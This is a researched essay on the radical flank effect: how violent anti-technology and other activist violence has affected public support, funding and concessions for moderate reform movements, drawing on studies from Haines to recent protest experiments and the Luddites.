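# How violent anti-technology activism has affected the legitimacy of moderate reform movements

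## Violent activists, moderate reformers and the meaning of legitimacy

People have opposed new technologies for as long as there has been industrial machinery. Those who object to a machine, a crop or a line of research usually petition, publish, sue, vote or march, but a few have burned buildings, sent bombs or threatened the people doing the work. These attacks harm their victims first of all, but they also affect people who share some of the attackers' worries and want to address them through law and public argument. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the effect that the more extreme part of a movement has on the standing and success of the rest. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. Scholars have reported both, and in a number of studies they detected neither.

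### Where the lines fall

Moderates here are people and groups who seek to regulate, slow or reform a technology by lawful or openly nonviolent means. The radical flank is the part of the same movement whose demands or tactics are clearly more extreme. Suppose a company is building a research laboratory on the edge of a town, and residents collect signatures for a stricter licence. Some of them block the access road by sitting on it until the police carry them away. This is nonviolent disruption, which breaks the law but doesn't hurt anyone or destroy anything. One night somebody wrecks a parked excavator. This is sabotage, the deliberate destruction of property without intent to hurt anyone. A month later somebody sets fire to the empty, half-finished building, and the director receives a credible death threat. Both count as violence, which covers physical attacks on people, arson, bombing,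 and credible threats of any of these.

Arson is hard to classify because whoever lit the fire may have made sure that the building was empty, and may sincerely call the act sabotage. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, define violent action by harm or threatened harm to opponents and bystanders, so a fire that endangers no one could fall outside their definition. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, group property destruction and violence together as radical tactics. The reason for counting arson as violence is practical, since fires spread, firefighters go in, and an arsonist cannot guarantee that a building is empty. A researcher who counts every burned building will find far more violent flanks than one who counts only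 attacks on people, and may well reach a different conclusion about how those flanks affect moderates.

People in the dispute also use these labels to discredit their opponents or defend themselves. A company's lawyer may call protesters who block a road extremists, and a person who wrecked an excavator may argue that damaging a machine isn't violence. Chenoweth and Schock point out that governments sometimes label nonviolent movements violent or terrorist, or send in agents to provoke violence, because the public accepts repression more readily when it believes the targets are violent.

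"Radical" is also ambiguous because people use it to mean three things, which Chenoweth and Schock separate: the methods a group uses, the extent of the change it wants, and its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. These often go together, but they don't have to. Someone who writes a book calling for the end of industrial society has radical aims but conventional methods, while someone who burns a laboratory to get a labelling rule has a modest aim but a violent method. Simpson and colleagues note that earlier research had not tried to separate aims from tactics, because real radical groups tend to be extreme in both, and they designed their experiments to vary the two independently.

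Haines, in the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, describes radicalism and moderation as matters of how much legitimacy outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. On that view, an attack can change who counts as moderate even if the moderates do nothing. They may look more reasonable beside the attackers (contrast), or the public may lump them in with the attackers (assimilation).

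### Freeman, Haines and the money

The American political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975, in a book on the women's liberation movement. She applied it to groups such as lesbian and socialist feminists, whose goals went well beyond those of most of the movement. In Chenoweth and Schock's summary, Freeman argued that these groups' demands increased the bargaining power of reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women. Her argument concerned radical goals, so it does not automatically apply to violence.

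The sociologist Herbert Haines gave the idea its present name and its first systematic test in a 1984 article and a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In the book, he disputed the common belief that Black militants had damaged the American civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash. He argued that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organisations, and he looked for evidence in their financial records.

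*An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of the book, describes how Haines ordered seven organisations from most moderate to most radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). Haines then gathered figures for 1952 to 1970 on their "exogenous income", meaning money from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, clubs and government. The moderates' outside income should have fallen as militancy grew if radicals were hurting them, and risen if radicals were helping.

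The moderate civil rights groups' outside income began a general increase in 1957, and the movement's total income rose dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965, outside income fell for SNCC and CORE, by then the more militant groups. Haines concluded that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, because white donors who were alarmed by militant Black politics gave money to moderate groups. He argued that legislation followed a similar pattern, with officials choosing moderate demands over radical ones. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 in the middle of a racial crisis, yet the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, such as integrated schools and protected voting rights.

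The best-known objection concerns the data. Morgan observes that 46 percent of the outside income figures were either estimated or missing, and that Haines needed three pages of small-print footnotes to explain the gaps. This is a serious weakness, but much of the problem came from the SCLC and CORE, which would not disclose their full accounts. The records were considerably better for the NAACP and other moderate groups, whose income matters most to the argument. Morgan also asks how Haines chose his seven organisations. Haines relied on the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers to explain why white America warmed to the moderates, but neither group appears in the income figures.

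Other evidence from the period only partly fits Haines's account. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations working in education and the law. Haines would predict this, but a large foundation might well prefer established organisations in quiet times too. The news agency JTA, relaying a survey by the *Times*, reported that income from northern liberals had fallen for CORE and SNCC and also for King's SCLC, which had never given up nonviolence. The fall was partly due to accusations of anti-Semitism and "black racism" against some of the more extreme groups. Either donors punished the SCLC for what other groups said, or they no longer saw it as moderate. Haines himself places the SCLC nearer the radical end than the NAACP, which is consistent with the second explanation.

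The moderates' income began to climb in 1957, three years before activists founded SNCC and well before the large urban riots, so militancy cannot have started the rise, though it may have contributed later. For much of the period, the organisations in the study were "radical" because they sat in at lunch counters and rode segregated buses. Haines's work is therefore much weaker evidence about the effects of arson and bombs, though it remains the best early evidence that a movement's radical wing can help its moderate one.

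### Four measures of legitimacy

Haines's critics also questioned whether money was the right measure. Chenoweth and Schock class funding and attention as "process goals", which help a movement succeed but are distinct from success. This criticism is fair and applies to any single measure. Legitimacy here means acceptance of a group as a proper voice on its subject, and it has four signs.

Public support is the most familiar measure of legitimacy, and it shows in polls, votes and people's willingness to sign petitions or attend events. Access to officials means meetings with ministers and regulators, invitations to testify and seats on advisory bodies. Legal room to act means what a group may do without risking arrest, an injunction or surveillance. Money and members, the measure closest to Haines's, includes donations, grants, dues and volunteers.

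Donations to moderates and support from voters can move in opposite directions, as they did in the civil rights years. While the moderate groups Haines studied were collecting more money, violent protest was moving voters towards the Republicans. The political scientist Omar Wasow, whose 2015 work Chenoweth and Schock summarise, examined thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s and found that proximity to violent protest raised the Republican share of the vote, while more frequent nonviolent protest favoured the Democrats. In national surveys, more violent protest went with more people naming "law and order" as the country's greatest priority, and more nonviolent protest with more people naming civil rights. Wasow measured votes and priorities, not opinions of the NAACP, so his findings do not strictly contradict Haines's.

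A movement can lose legal room to protest even when polls don't show it. Ellefsen (2021) studied a British campaign against an animal-testing company in *The Unintended Consequences* and found that escalating repression had a "chilling effect" on lawful protest. Measures of legitimacy also change at different speeds, since donors can change their minds within weeks, whereas a criminal statute may remain in force long after the anger surrounding its passage has faded.

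### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Suppose that the fire at the invented laboratory happens in March and the government announces a moratorium on such laboratories in June. The government may have been preparing the moratorium since January, and the arsonist may have acted because the petitioners were about to win a compromise that fell short of abolition. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a flank may turn to radical tactics as a last effort to stand out from a moderate faction that is gaining attention and support. In a simple comparison, the radicals would then appear to have caused the moderates' success, when the prospect of that success had provoked them. The sociologist William Gamson, who studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, reached the related conclusion that violence was more a result of a movement's strength than a cause of it.

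Violence can also be wrongly blamed for a campaign's decline. As a campaign loses members, the few who remain may grow desperate, and one of them may burn something down. In hindsight, the violence may appear to have caused the decline. Violence and changes in support may also share a cause. An accident at a laboratory, for example, could prompt an arson attack and double the number of signatures on a petition in the same week, even if neither affected the other.

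In the largest comparison of its kind, Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Of the 48 campaigns with an armed flank, meaning an armed group active in the same country at the same time, 22 succeeded (46 percent). Of the 58 without one, 35 succeeded (60 percent). A gap of that size could easily be chance, and they found no significant effect in either direction after controlling for other factors. But campaigns with armed flanks drew about 50,000 participants on average, against about 100,000 for the others, after adjusting for population. Since larger campaigns succeed more often, violence might reduce the chance of success by discouraging participation. They concede that causation could run the other way, with poor turnout encouraging some people to take up arms. For their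 closer case studies, they therefore chose countries where the armed struggle either came before the nonviolent campaign or began when participation was at its peak.

This null result is hard to interpret. Armed flanks may have no effect, or they may help in one country and hurt in another, leaving an average near zero. Chenoweth and Schock also call their results only suggestive because the sample is small. Campaigns to bring down dictators also differ greatly from a residents' association that wants a licence condition changed. The rest of the literature has its own bias, since most studies that report positive effects examine a single movement, often an American one, as Chenoweth and Schock note.

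Experiments avoid the problem of reverse causation. Researchers randomly choose which participants read about a violent group, so nothing the moderates have done can explain a difference in responses between those who read about it and those who didn't. But participants read only a page of text about a movement and answer within minutes, while the political process may take years. For historical cases, the best substitutes are a careful chronology and, where one exists, a comparable place where nobody resorted to violence.

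### Stopping a technology and gaining a voice

Gamson measured two kinds of success separately. A group could win "new advantages", meaning some of what it demanded, or "acceptance" as a legitimate participant in politics. The same distinction applies to technology disputes. After the fire, the company might give up the site because no insurer will cover it. The residents no longer have a laboratory next door, but the mayor has stopped returning their calls and a police officer now sits at the back of their meetings. Or their chairwoman might get a seat on a national advisory committee while the laboratory opens on schedule. Moderates can therefore lose legitimacy when a project is cancelled and gain it when the project goes ahead. Many would not consider the cancellation a victory anyway, since they wanted the work done under better rules and now have nothing to negotiate over.

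The historical cases shed light on different outcomes among these. The strongest evidence that disorder can win concessions comes from the Luddites and the "Captain Swing" rioters, who broke textile and threshing machines in early nineteenth-century England, and from the armed Basque group ETA, which attacked the Lemóniz nuclear plant. Ted Kaczynski, the American whom the press called the Unabomber, killed three people and got his manifesto against industrial society into print. Other critics of technology then had to decide how to respond to an argument that resembled some of their own. Activists who tore up trials of genetically modified crops committed far more sabotage than violence, at a time when governments were still deciding how to regulate the crops. Opponents of animal research ranged from lawful campaigners to arsonists, and their case is the most relevant to activists' legal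 freedom to act, because new criminal laws followed the attacks. The attacks on AI companies in 2025 and 2026 are the most recent case and the hardest to judge, because the politics around them has not yet settled.

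## How violence by some activists changes public opinion of the others

Of the four signs of legitimacy, public support is the easiest to study by experiment. Several teams have studied it this way in the 2020s, mostly with invented climate and animal rights groups. Some found that violence by one group raised support for a peaceful group in the same movement. Others found that it reduced support for the violent group and damaged the cause. Much of the disagreement arises because participants rated different groups and had read different things beforehand.

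### From a news story to a signature

Suppose a man in the next town first hears of the invented laboratory when he reads that somebody has set fire to it. A few days later, a volunteer from the residents' association asks him to sign a petition for a stricter licence. He wants to know what sort of people these are, but he has no fixed scale for how extreme a residents' association is, so he judges it by comparison.

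After an arson attack on a laboratory, a man asked to sign a moderate group's petition against it may react in either of two ways, even though the group has behaved the same in both cases. In the first, called contrast, he compares the petition with the arson, finds it milder than he would have a week earlier, and signs. In the second, called assimilation or guilt by association, he puts the arsonist and the volunteer with the petition into one mental category, "people who are against the laboratory". She then seems a little more dangerous to him than she would have a week earlier, and he declines to sign.

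Simpson and colleagues explain the link between the comparison and the signature by identification, the feeling that the members of a group are people like oneself. Most people consider themselves reasonable, so a group that looks more reasonable by comparison also seems more like them. This makes them identify with it more easily, and people tend to support groups they identify with. Assimilation lowers support through the same steps. The team also tested whether people's beliefs about others' opinions affect their support. If the man assumes that his neighbours disapprove of arsonists, he may also assume that they prefer the residents' association, and he may feel more comfortable joining it.

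Simpson and colleagues suggest that people who hear about radicals and moderates in quick succession are more likely to contrast them, while a longer gap allows a bad impression of the radicals to spread to the whole category. They also point out that people draw vague boundaries around movements, so one group's violence may also affect opinion of groups in neighbouring movements. This matters for critics of technology because a bomber with a grievance against industry in general belongs to no obvious organisation, and the public could group him with environmentalists, trade unionists or nobody.

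### Two groups side by side

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants, with equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. They first read about an activist group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, doused streets and delivery trucks with the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers and meat producers. All participants then read the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations with singing and speeches.

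The climate experiment had 1,656 participants and the same structure. One group's demands and tactics varied. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The peaceful group, Global Warming Warning, lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and trained local people.

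In both experiments, participants supported a peaceful group more after reading about another group's radical tactics. Support for People Against Cruelty to Animals averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among participants who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about moderate ones. Support for Global Warming Warning, the peaceful climate group, averaged 73.15 against 69.31 out of 100. Participants who had read about radical tactics also said they were more willing to attend one of the climate group's events or sign one of its petitions (53.13 against 48.88). They rated its tactics as less radical (14.94 against 19.14) and identified with it more (59.02 against 53.78), which are the intermediate steps the contrast account predicts. Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they liked these groups, but not in how the radicals affected their view of the moderates.

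The radicals' aims had little effect on how people viewed the moderates. In the climate experiment, an extreme agenda had no significant effect on any rating of the peaceful group, and in the animal rights experiment it raised identification with that group but not support for it. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust deeds more than mission statements, since a group can word its mission statement to suit its audience. If so, an author who calls for the end of industrial society but harms nobody does little to make moderates look better by comparison. Support for the moderates was 5.17 in the animal rights experiment and 72.80 in the climate one when the flank had both extreme aims and extreme tactics, as is usual in real movements, compared with 4.90 and 68.44 when the flank was moderate in both.

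Every participant read about two groups, so these comparisons set a violent flank against a second peaceful group. That is an odd baseline, because the usual alternative to a real arson attack is no news at all. The explanation of how the effect arises is also less secure than the overall result. The researchers measured identification but did not manipulate it, and some participants may have identified with a group because they already supported it. The results also showed a trace of assimilation. When the researchers statistically removed the part of the climate group's gain explained by participants' guesses about other people's opinions, the radicals' remaining direct effect on support was negative. Contrast and assimilation may well operate together, with contrast slightly stronger under these conditions.

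### Small effects and small samples

A difference of 0.24 on a seven-point scale is hard to judge on its own. Psychologists compare results across studies by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. They call the result d. In the animal rights experiment the standard deviation was about 1.70, and in the climate experiment it was about 27.8:

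d = (5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 ≈ 0.14

d = (73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The two experiments found nearly the same small effect. If people who read about radical tactics were randomly paired with people who read about moderate ones, the first person would feel warmer towards the peaceful group in about 54 of every 100 pairs. If the tactics made no difference, the figure would be 50.

Small effects need large samples. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people they need in each of two groups is then roughly

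n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two standards. For d = 0.14 this gives 800 people per group, or 1,600 altogether. The climate experiment was just large enough. The animal rights experiment had about two chances in three of detecting an effect of this size.

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments for *The Radical Flank* before they had seen these results. In the British study, 485 people read an invented news story about a university that was cutting the green food options at its catered events. A group called PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. In one version, a smaller group, SuperGreens, was equally peaceful. In another, its members harassed people who ignored their petition, and a security guard was hurt at their demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg on a seven-point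 scale was 3.36 when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. This effect (d = 0.50) was more than three times as large as in the earlier experiments.

Their American study, with 455 participants, concerned a campaign to ban fracking in one county. The radical group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property at a fracking site. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.56 to 3.83 (d = 0.16). The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 150 people in each of the two relevant conditions, the study would have missed an effect of 0.14 about three times in four. The American story also described the radicals and moderates as former members of one organisation who had split over tactics, while the British story gave them no shared past, which could affect how readers categorise the groups. Dasch and colleagues mention this as one possible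 reason for the different results, though the country, the issue and the kind of violence also differed.

Both studies also reported gains for the moderates after adjusting for how each participant rated the radicals. This adjustment is questionable because reading about violence had lowered the radicals' ratings, and people who liked one group tended to like the other. Correcting for the lower ratings therefore raises the estimate for the moderates almost automatically.

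One result from Britain is hard to reconcile with the idea that moderates gain because they look milder. Participants rated PlanetVeg as slightly *more* extreme when SuperGreens was violent (2.32 against 2.08), although the text about PlanetVeg was identical. In the American study this rating did not change significantly. British participants also identified more with PlanetVeg when SuperGreens was violent (d = 0.31). That identification may well explain the moderates' gain, but something other than a milder appearance must have increased it. Perhaps participants wanted to side with the decent people in the story.

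In the American data, moderates gained significantly from the contrast among people who sympathised with environmental causes, but gained nothing among the unsympathetic. The difference between the two groups was not itself significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the contrast makes existing sympathisers warmer towards moderates but does little to win over sceptics, whose votes a reform campaign may also need.

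In December 2025, *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) repeated the British study with 127 people and failed to replicate its result, finding almost no effect (d = 0.03). Kane chose the sample size by assuming a true effect of 0.50, for which 128 people are enough. If the true effect is 0.14, a sample of 127 has only about a one in eight chance of detecting it. The 95 percent confidence interval, meaning the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.32 to 0.38. This range excludes 0.50 but includes a small gain, no effect and a moderate loss.

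The replication is therefore strong evidence against the large British figure but hardly any evidence against the smaller one. Even the first conclusion calls for some caution, because Kane recruited Americans and the original participants were British. Kane also notes that the new sample had fewer women and fewer conservatives, that the share of college graduates differed by chance by 15 percentage points between the two conditions, and that many participants may not have read the comprehension questions carefully.

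### When there is only one group to judge

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It describes six experiments (with 3,399 participants, according to the psychology site Psyciencia) on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants read about either moderate or extreme protests, where "extreme" covered both harm to others and serious disruption, such as blocking a highway. Extreme actions lowered support for the movement in all six experiments, and for its central cause in five.

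In the later experiments, participants judged the extreme actions immoral, which weakened their emotional connection to the movement, and they then identified with it less and supported it less. Sharing the activists' politics did little to prevent this reaction. *The Activist's Dilemma*, an account of the research for Stanford's business school (Nittle, 2021), describes how conservative participants came to view anti-abortion activists less favourably when the activists blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberal participants reacted similarly to protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally.

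Feinberg and Willer also worked with Simpson on the experiments with paired groups, and the two sets of findings are largely compatible. Participants in 2020 rated the people who had taken extreme action, while the positive result in 2022 came from asking about the moderate group. When the 2022 participants were asked about the radical animal rights group itself, support was again lower when it used radical tactics (2.99) than when it used moderate ones (3.94). This loss of almost a full point was larger than the moderate group's gain of about a quarter of a point.

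The results on support for the cause are harder to reconcile. In the 2022 experiments, radical tactics did not reduce support for climate policies or people's readiness to eat less meat. One plausible reason is that participants had also read about a moderate group with the same concern, so they could dislike the radicals and still agree that the climate was a problem. Participants in the 2020 experiments read about only one group and may have judged the cause by its conduct. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it matters for real attacks because most coverage after a bombing is about the bomber. A reader who has never heard of the moderates is in much the same position as the 2020 participants, and moderates can benefit from the contrast only if people know they exist.

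Other recent studies of climate activism have found mixed effects. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which Nylund and colleagues asked 178 Australian students and 511 British adults about climate activists who either rallied with placards or blockaded a building and spray-painted it. The blockaders lost support, but the wider climate movement did not. For *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens gave about 1,700 people in Germany a report of a protest near the transport ministry in Berlin, either in a park or on the road. Readers disliked the road blockade, but their support for the protesters' demands did not change significantly. The researchers recruited participants through social media and their own mailing list, and two-thirds were men, so the sample represents German opinion poorly. All of these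 studies examined nonviolent disruption or, at most, minor damage.

Nittle reports that Feinberg and colleagues surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take part in extreme protest. These activists believed that such actions would increase popular support for their causes. A group that turns to extreme tactics may therefore have misjudged how the public would react, rather than chosen to sacrifice its own reputation to help moderate groups.

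### Larger tests in France and Austria

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, which was much better able than Kane's to detect a small effect. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their plan before they collected data. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and their answers were compared with those of a control group. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

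If the researchers divided their participants evenly, each of the five conditions had about 1,600 people, twice the number needed to detect an effect of 0.14. With groups that large, the study would miss such an effect only two or three times in a hundred. The null result seriously challenges the idea that violence reliably helps moderates through public opinion. It doesn't cancel the earlier findings, since the comparison was with a control condition rather than a second peaceful group, and French readers may react differently from American ones. But anyone who wants to apply the positive result to a new country or movement has to explain why it did not appear in the largest of these samples.

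*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, offers one possible explanation. Participants read about a moderate climate group that either endorsed another group's actions or distanced itself from them. When the other group was violent or destructive, support for the moderates rose only if they rejected its actions (d = 0.48). If they endorsed its actions, the effect was indistinguishable from zero (d = 0.07). Participants saw moderates who distanced themselves as less radical and identified with them more. The experiment had no condition in which the moderates stayed silent, so it cannot show how much support silence would lose them. It does suggest that observers categorise groups partly by what the groups themselves say.

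Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a series on a University of Hamburg blog, summarises a systematic review of research on flank effects by Chamberlain and Madsen (2025). Radical groups can strengthen or weaken moderates, and studies rarely find no effect. That rarity may partly reflect publication bias, because researchers and journals have long preferred findings that show an effect, and results like the French and American ones, which found no gain, can go unpublished. When a flank uses violence, "a negative radical flank effect seems more likely". According to the same summary, the public does not have to like a radical group for moderates to benefit, but it has to find the group's concerns understandable and must not think that the group has crossed a moral line, for example by attacking people.

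### What a page of text leaves out

The most violent of these invented radical flanks injured a security guard, rioted or threw stones at cars, but none killed anyone. A murder would make the moderates look gentler by comparison, but it would also make the whole subject more repellent. The data don't show which effect would be stronger, so applying the result for thrown bottles to a letter bomb is a guess.

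The groups were invented too, so participants had no earlier opinion of them. People who already distrust a real organisation may read an attack as confirmation, while its long-standing supporters may not change their minds. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that presenting the two groups so close together probably favoured contrast, and they call for studies that leave more time between them. Asking for ratings one after another is also a problem, because someone who has just given one group a 2 may give the next a 6 to mark the difference, without feeling any warmer towards it.

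Opponents were also missing. After a real attack, a company, a minister or a hostile newspaper may argue that the moderates supplied the ideas, shared members with the attackers or refused to condemn the violence. Simpson and colleagues expect such efforts to reduce the benefit moderates get from being contrasted with radicals and, in an extreme case, to leave them worse off. German coverage of climate protest partly illustrates this. Meyer and colleagues found that reports on the road-blocking group Last Generation focused on extremism and criminality, while reports on the school-strike movement Fridays for Future usually covered its demands. That distinction helps a moderate group. But right-wing populist outlets tended to treat all climate protest as criminal, and their readers learned to associate the two groups.

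Experiments may also undervalue what radicals contribute, because every participant gets the same amount to read, so the results don't reflect the extra attention radicals can attract. An article in Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements, notes that small demonstrations with placards seldom make the news, whereas a video of activists throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting drew almost 50 million views on Twitter. Most of the coverage may be about the tactic, the article adds, but people probably still think about the climate more than they would have otherwise. Moderates could gain from this larger audience even if the contrast with radicals didn't make them look better. Violence may not bring them useful attention, however, since reporters covering an arson attack will mostly focus on who did it.

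### Motorways, riots and votes

Field studies capture the influence of opponents, press coverage and history, but they lack random assignment. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) examines a week of protests in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil, a British group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25, the motorway around London. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests about Friends of the Earth, an established environmental organisation that campaigns lawfully. Support for it rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and to support it more.

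This is the best evidence that a flank effect can occur with real organisations and ordinary news coverage, and the effect appeared within two weeks. But awareness of Just Stop Oil was not randomly assigned. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt was taking place at the same time, and people who followed climate news closely that fortnight could have learned more about the motorway protests and warmed to environmental groups without either change causing the other. There were also signs of polarisation. Among people who initially felt little connection to moderate climate groups, greater awareness of the protests tended to go with lower support for climate policy. Just Stop Oil was also blocking traffic, which is nonviolent disruption, so it would be a mistake to cite the M25 protests as evidence about arson.

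The most thorough field study of violent protest is Omar Wasow's 2020 work on the American 1960s, a fuller version of the county research on protest and voting. He estimated that in overwhelmingly white counties, being near nonviolent protest raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while being near violent protest lowered it by between 2.2 and 5.4 points. The obvious objection is that riots may have broken out where white voters were already turning to the Republicans.

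Wasow used rainfall to estimate how violent protests affected the 1968 presidential vote. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April, violent protests broke out in 137 places, and rain kept some people off the streets. Because rainfall doesn't depend on local politics, comparing wet and dry places comes close to a random experiment. Wasow estimated that the violence reduced the Democratic share in white counties by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in that November's election. Rain before the assassination, or later in April when the unrest had largely ended, had no detectable relationship with the vote, as one would expect if the riots themselves were responsible. Simpler comparisons gave a loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

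Even a loss of two points may have decided the 1968 election. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April violence, and the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, won about three-quarters of the simulations. Humphrey had been a leading sponsor of the Civil Rights Act, so the voters who left him turned against an ally of the moderates, who had no part in the riots. Protests probably influenced voters partly through press coverage. Headlines about civil rights rose and fell with nonviolent protest, and headlines about riots with violent protest.

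Wasow studied an unusual period, however. The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century and that the destruction was far greater than anything more recent, which makes comparison difficult. Enos and two colleagues also found a shift in the opposite direction in Los Angeles, where voters became more liberal on some education measures after violent protest.

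Dasch and colleagues mention several more field results, which conflict. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the city's anti-austerity movement. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives who lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent protest appeared more favourable to the protesters' main policy goals. In the study closest to disputes over technology, Farrer and Klein (2022) found that the Green Party in the United States received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. Saboteurs may have been more active in places where the party was already failing, and few Americans vote Green anywhere. But if the sabotage caused the loss, voters were holding a lawful party responsible for damage done by other people.

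## When disorder wins concessions: the Luddites, Captain Swing and the Lemóniz nuclear plant

A government may give way to a movement even when its violent members have turned voters against it. Besides public opinion, a minister deciding on a licence or a law must consider how many soldiers or police the dispute will tie up and whether anyone will still agree to work on the site. An attack that most people condemn can worsen these problems until granting part of what the attackers want is easier than refusing. Haines made a similar argument about the American civil rights laws of the 1960s. Whether moderates benefit depends on what the authorities concede and to whom.

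### Gupta's game

In 2002 the political scientist Devashree Gupta, with regional nationalist movements in mind, modelled this logic as a game in which each side considers what the other will do. The moderates first decide whether to separate themselves clearly from the radicals. The authorities then decide whether to make concessions. If they refuse, the result depends on whether they are strong enough to suppress the movement.

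| Moderates | Authorities | Result for moderates | Result for radicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate themselves | Concede | Gain | Lose |
| Separate themselves | Refuse, and are strong | Lose | Lose |
| Separate themselves | Refuse, and are weak | Lose | Gain |
| Stay close | Concede | Gain | Gain |
| Stay close | Refuse, and are strong | Lose | Lose |
| Stay close | Refuse, and are weak | Gain | Gain |

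Gupta uses the term "positive radical flank effect" only for the top row, where the authorities satisfy the moderates and give the radicals nothing. Her negative effect occurs when weak authorities refuse and the radicals take over the movement. When both groups gain or both lose, she describes the whole movement as stronger or weaker.

Separating from the radicals helps moderates only if it changes how the authorities respond. In the table, for any given response, moderates who stay close to the radicals do at least as well as those who separate, and they do better when weak authorities refuse. Separation may well change the response, because a government that can tell the two groups apart can concede something to the moderates without rewarding the people who set the fire. Companies reason similarly about nonviolent pressure. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office supplier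 Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help.

The model leaves out a good deal, including the radicals' own choices, and real governments are seldom simply strong or weak. It is also hard to test, since historians tend to call a government weak after they have seen it give in. The part about strength has some independent support. *Waves of Contention*, a comparison of the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, concludes that a radical flank does not help before or at the peak of a wave of protest if state repression is heavy.

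### What a concession costs

The authorities' choice comes down to a comparison of costs. A government that thinks only about costs will concede when

(p − q) × D > C + R

where p is the chance of further serious disorder if it refuses, q is the chance if it concedes, D is the cost of that disorder, C is the cost of the concession itself, and R is the cost of seeming to reward violence, mainly the encouragement it gives to the next group with a grievance.

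The numbers in this example are invented. After the fire at the laboratory, the government estimates the chance of further attacks at 60 percent if it does nothing and 20 percent if it tightens the licence. Further attacks would cause £50 million of damage, so a stricter licence would avert an expected £20 million. The licence would cost £8 million, and appearing to reward arson would cost another £15 million. That total of £23 million exceeds the expected benefit of £20 million, so the government refuses to tighten the licence.

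Suppose that the residents' association has condemned the fire so clearly that ministers can present the licence as an answer to its petition. This cuts the cost of seeming to reward violence to £5 million and the total to £13 million, so the government concedes. But if the arsonists want no laboratory at all, a stricter licence will not satisfy them. It might only reduce the chance of further attacks from 60 to 50 percent, which is worth £5 million, so the government refuses again. Moderates are in a weak bargaining position here because they cannot promise to end attacks they don't control.

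Public disapproval of the attackers affects the sum mainly through R, so a large enough threat can outweigh that disapproval. R is also the easiest term to neglect, because a later government will probably bear the consequences.

### The Luddites and Gravener Henson's bill

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. The movement began among the framework-knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings and lace on hand-operated frames that many of them rented from their employers, the hosiers. The knitters accepted the stocking frame, which was more than two centuries old, but objected to hosiers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings cut from a single sheet of cloth, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship and cut piece rates. By February 1812 they had destroyed roughly a thousand frames, often those of the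 hosiers with the worst reputations. In Yorkshire, where the machines did replace skilled cloth-finishers, Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall, in April 1812.

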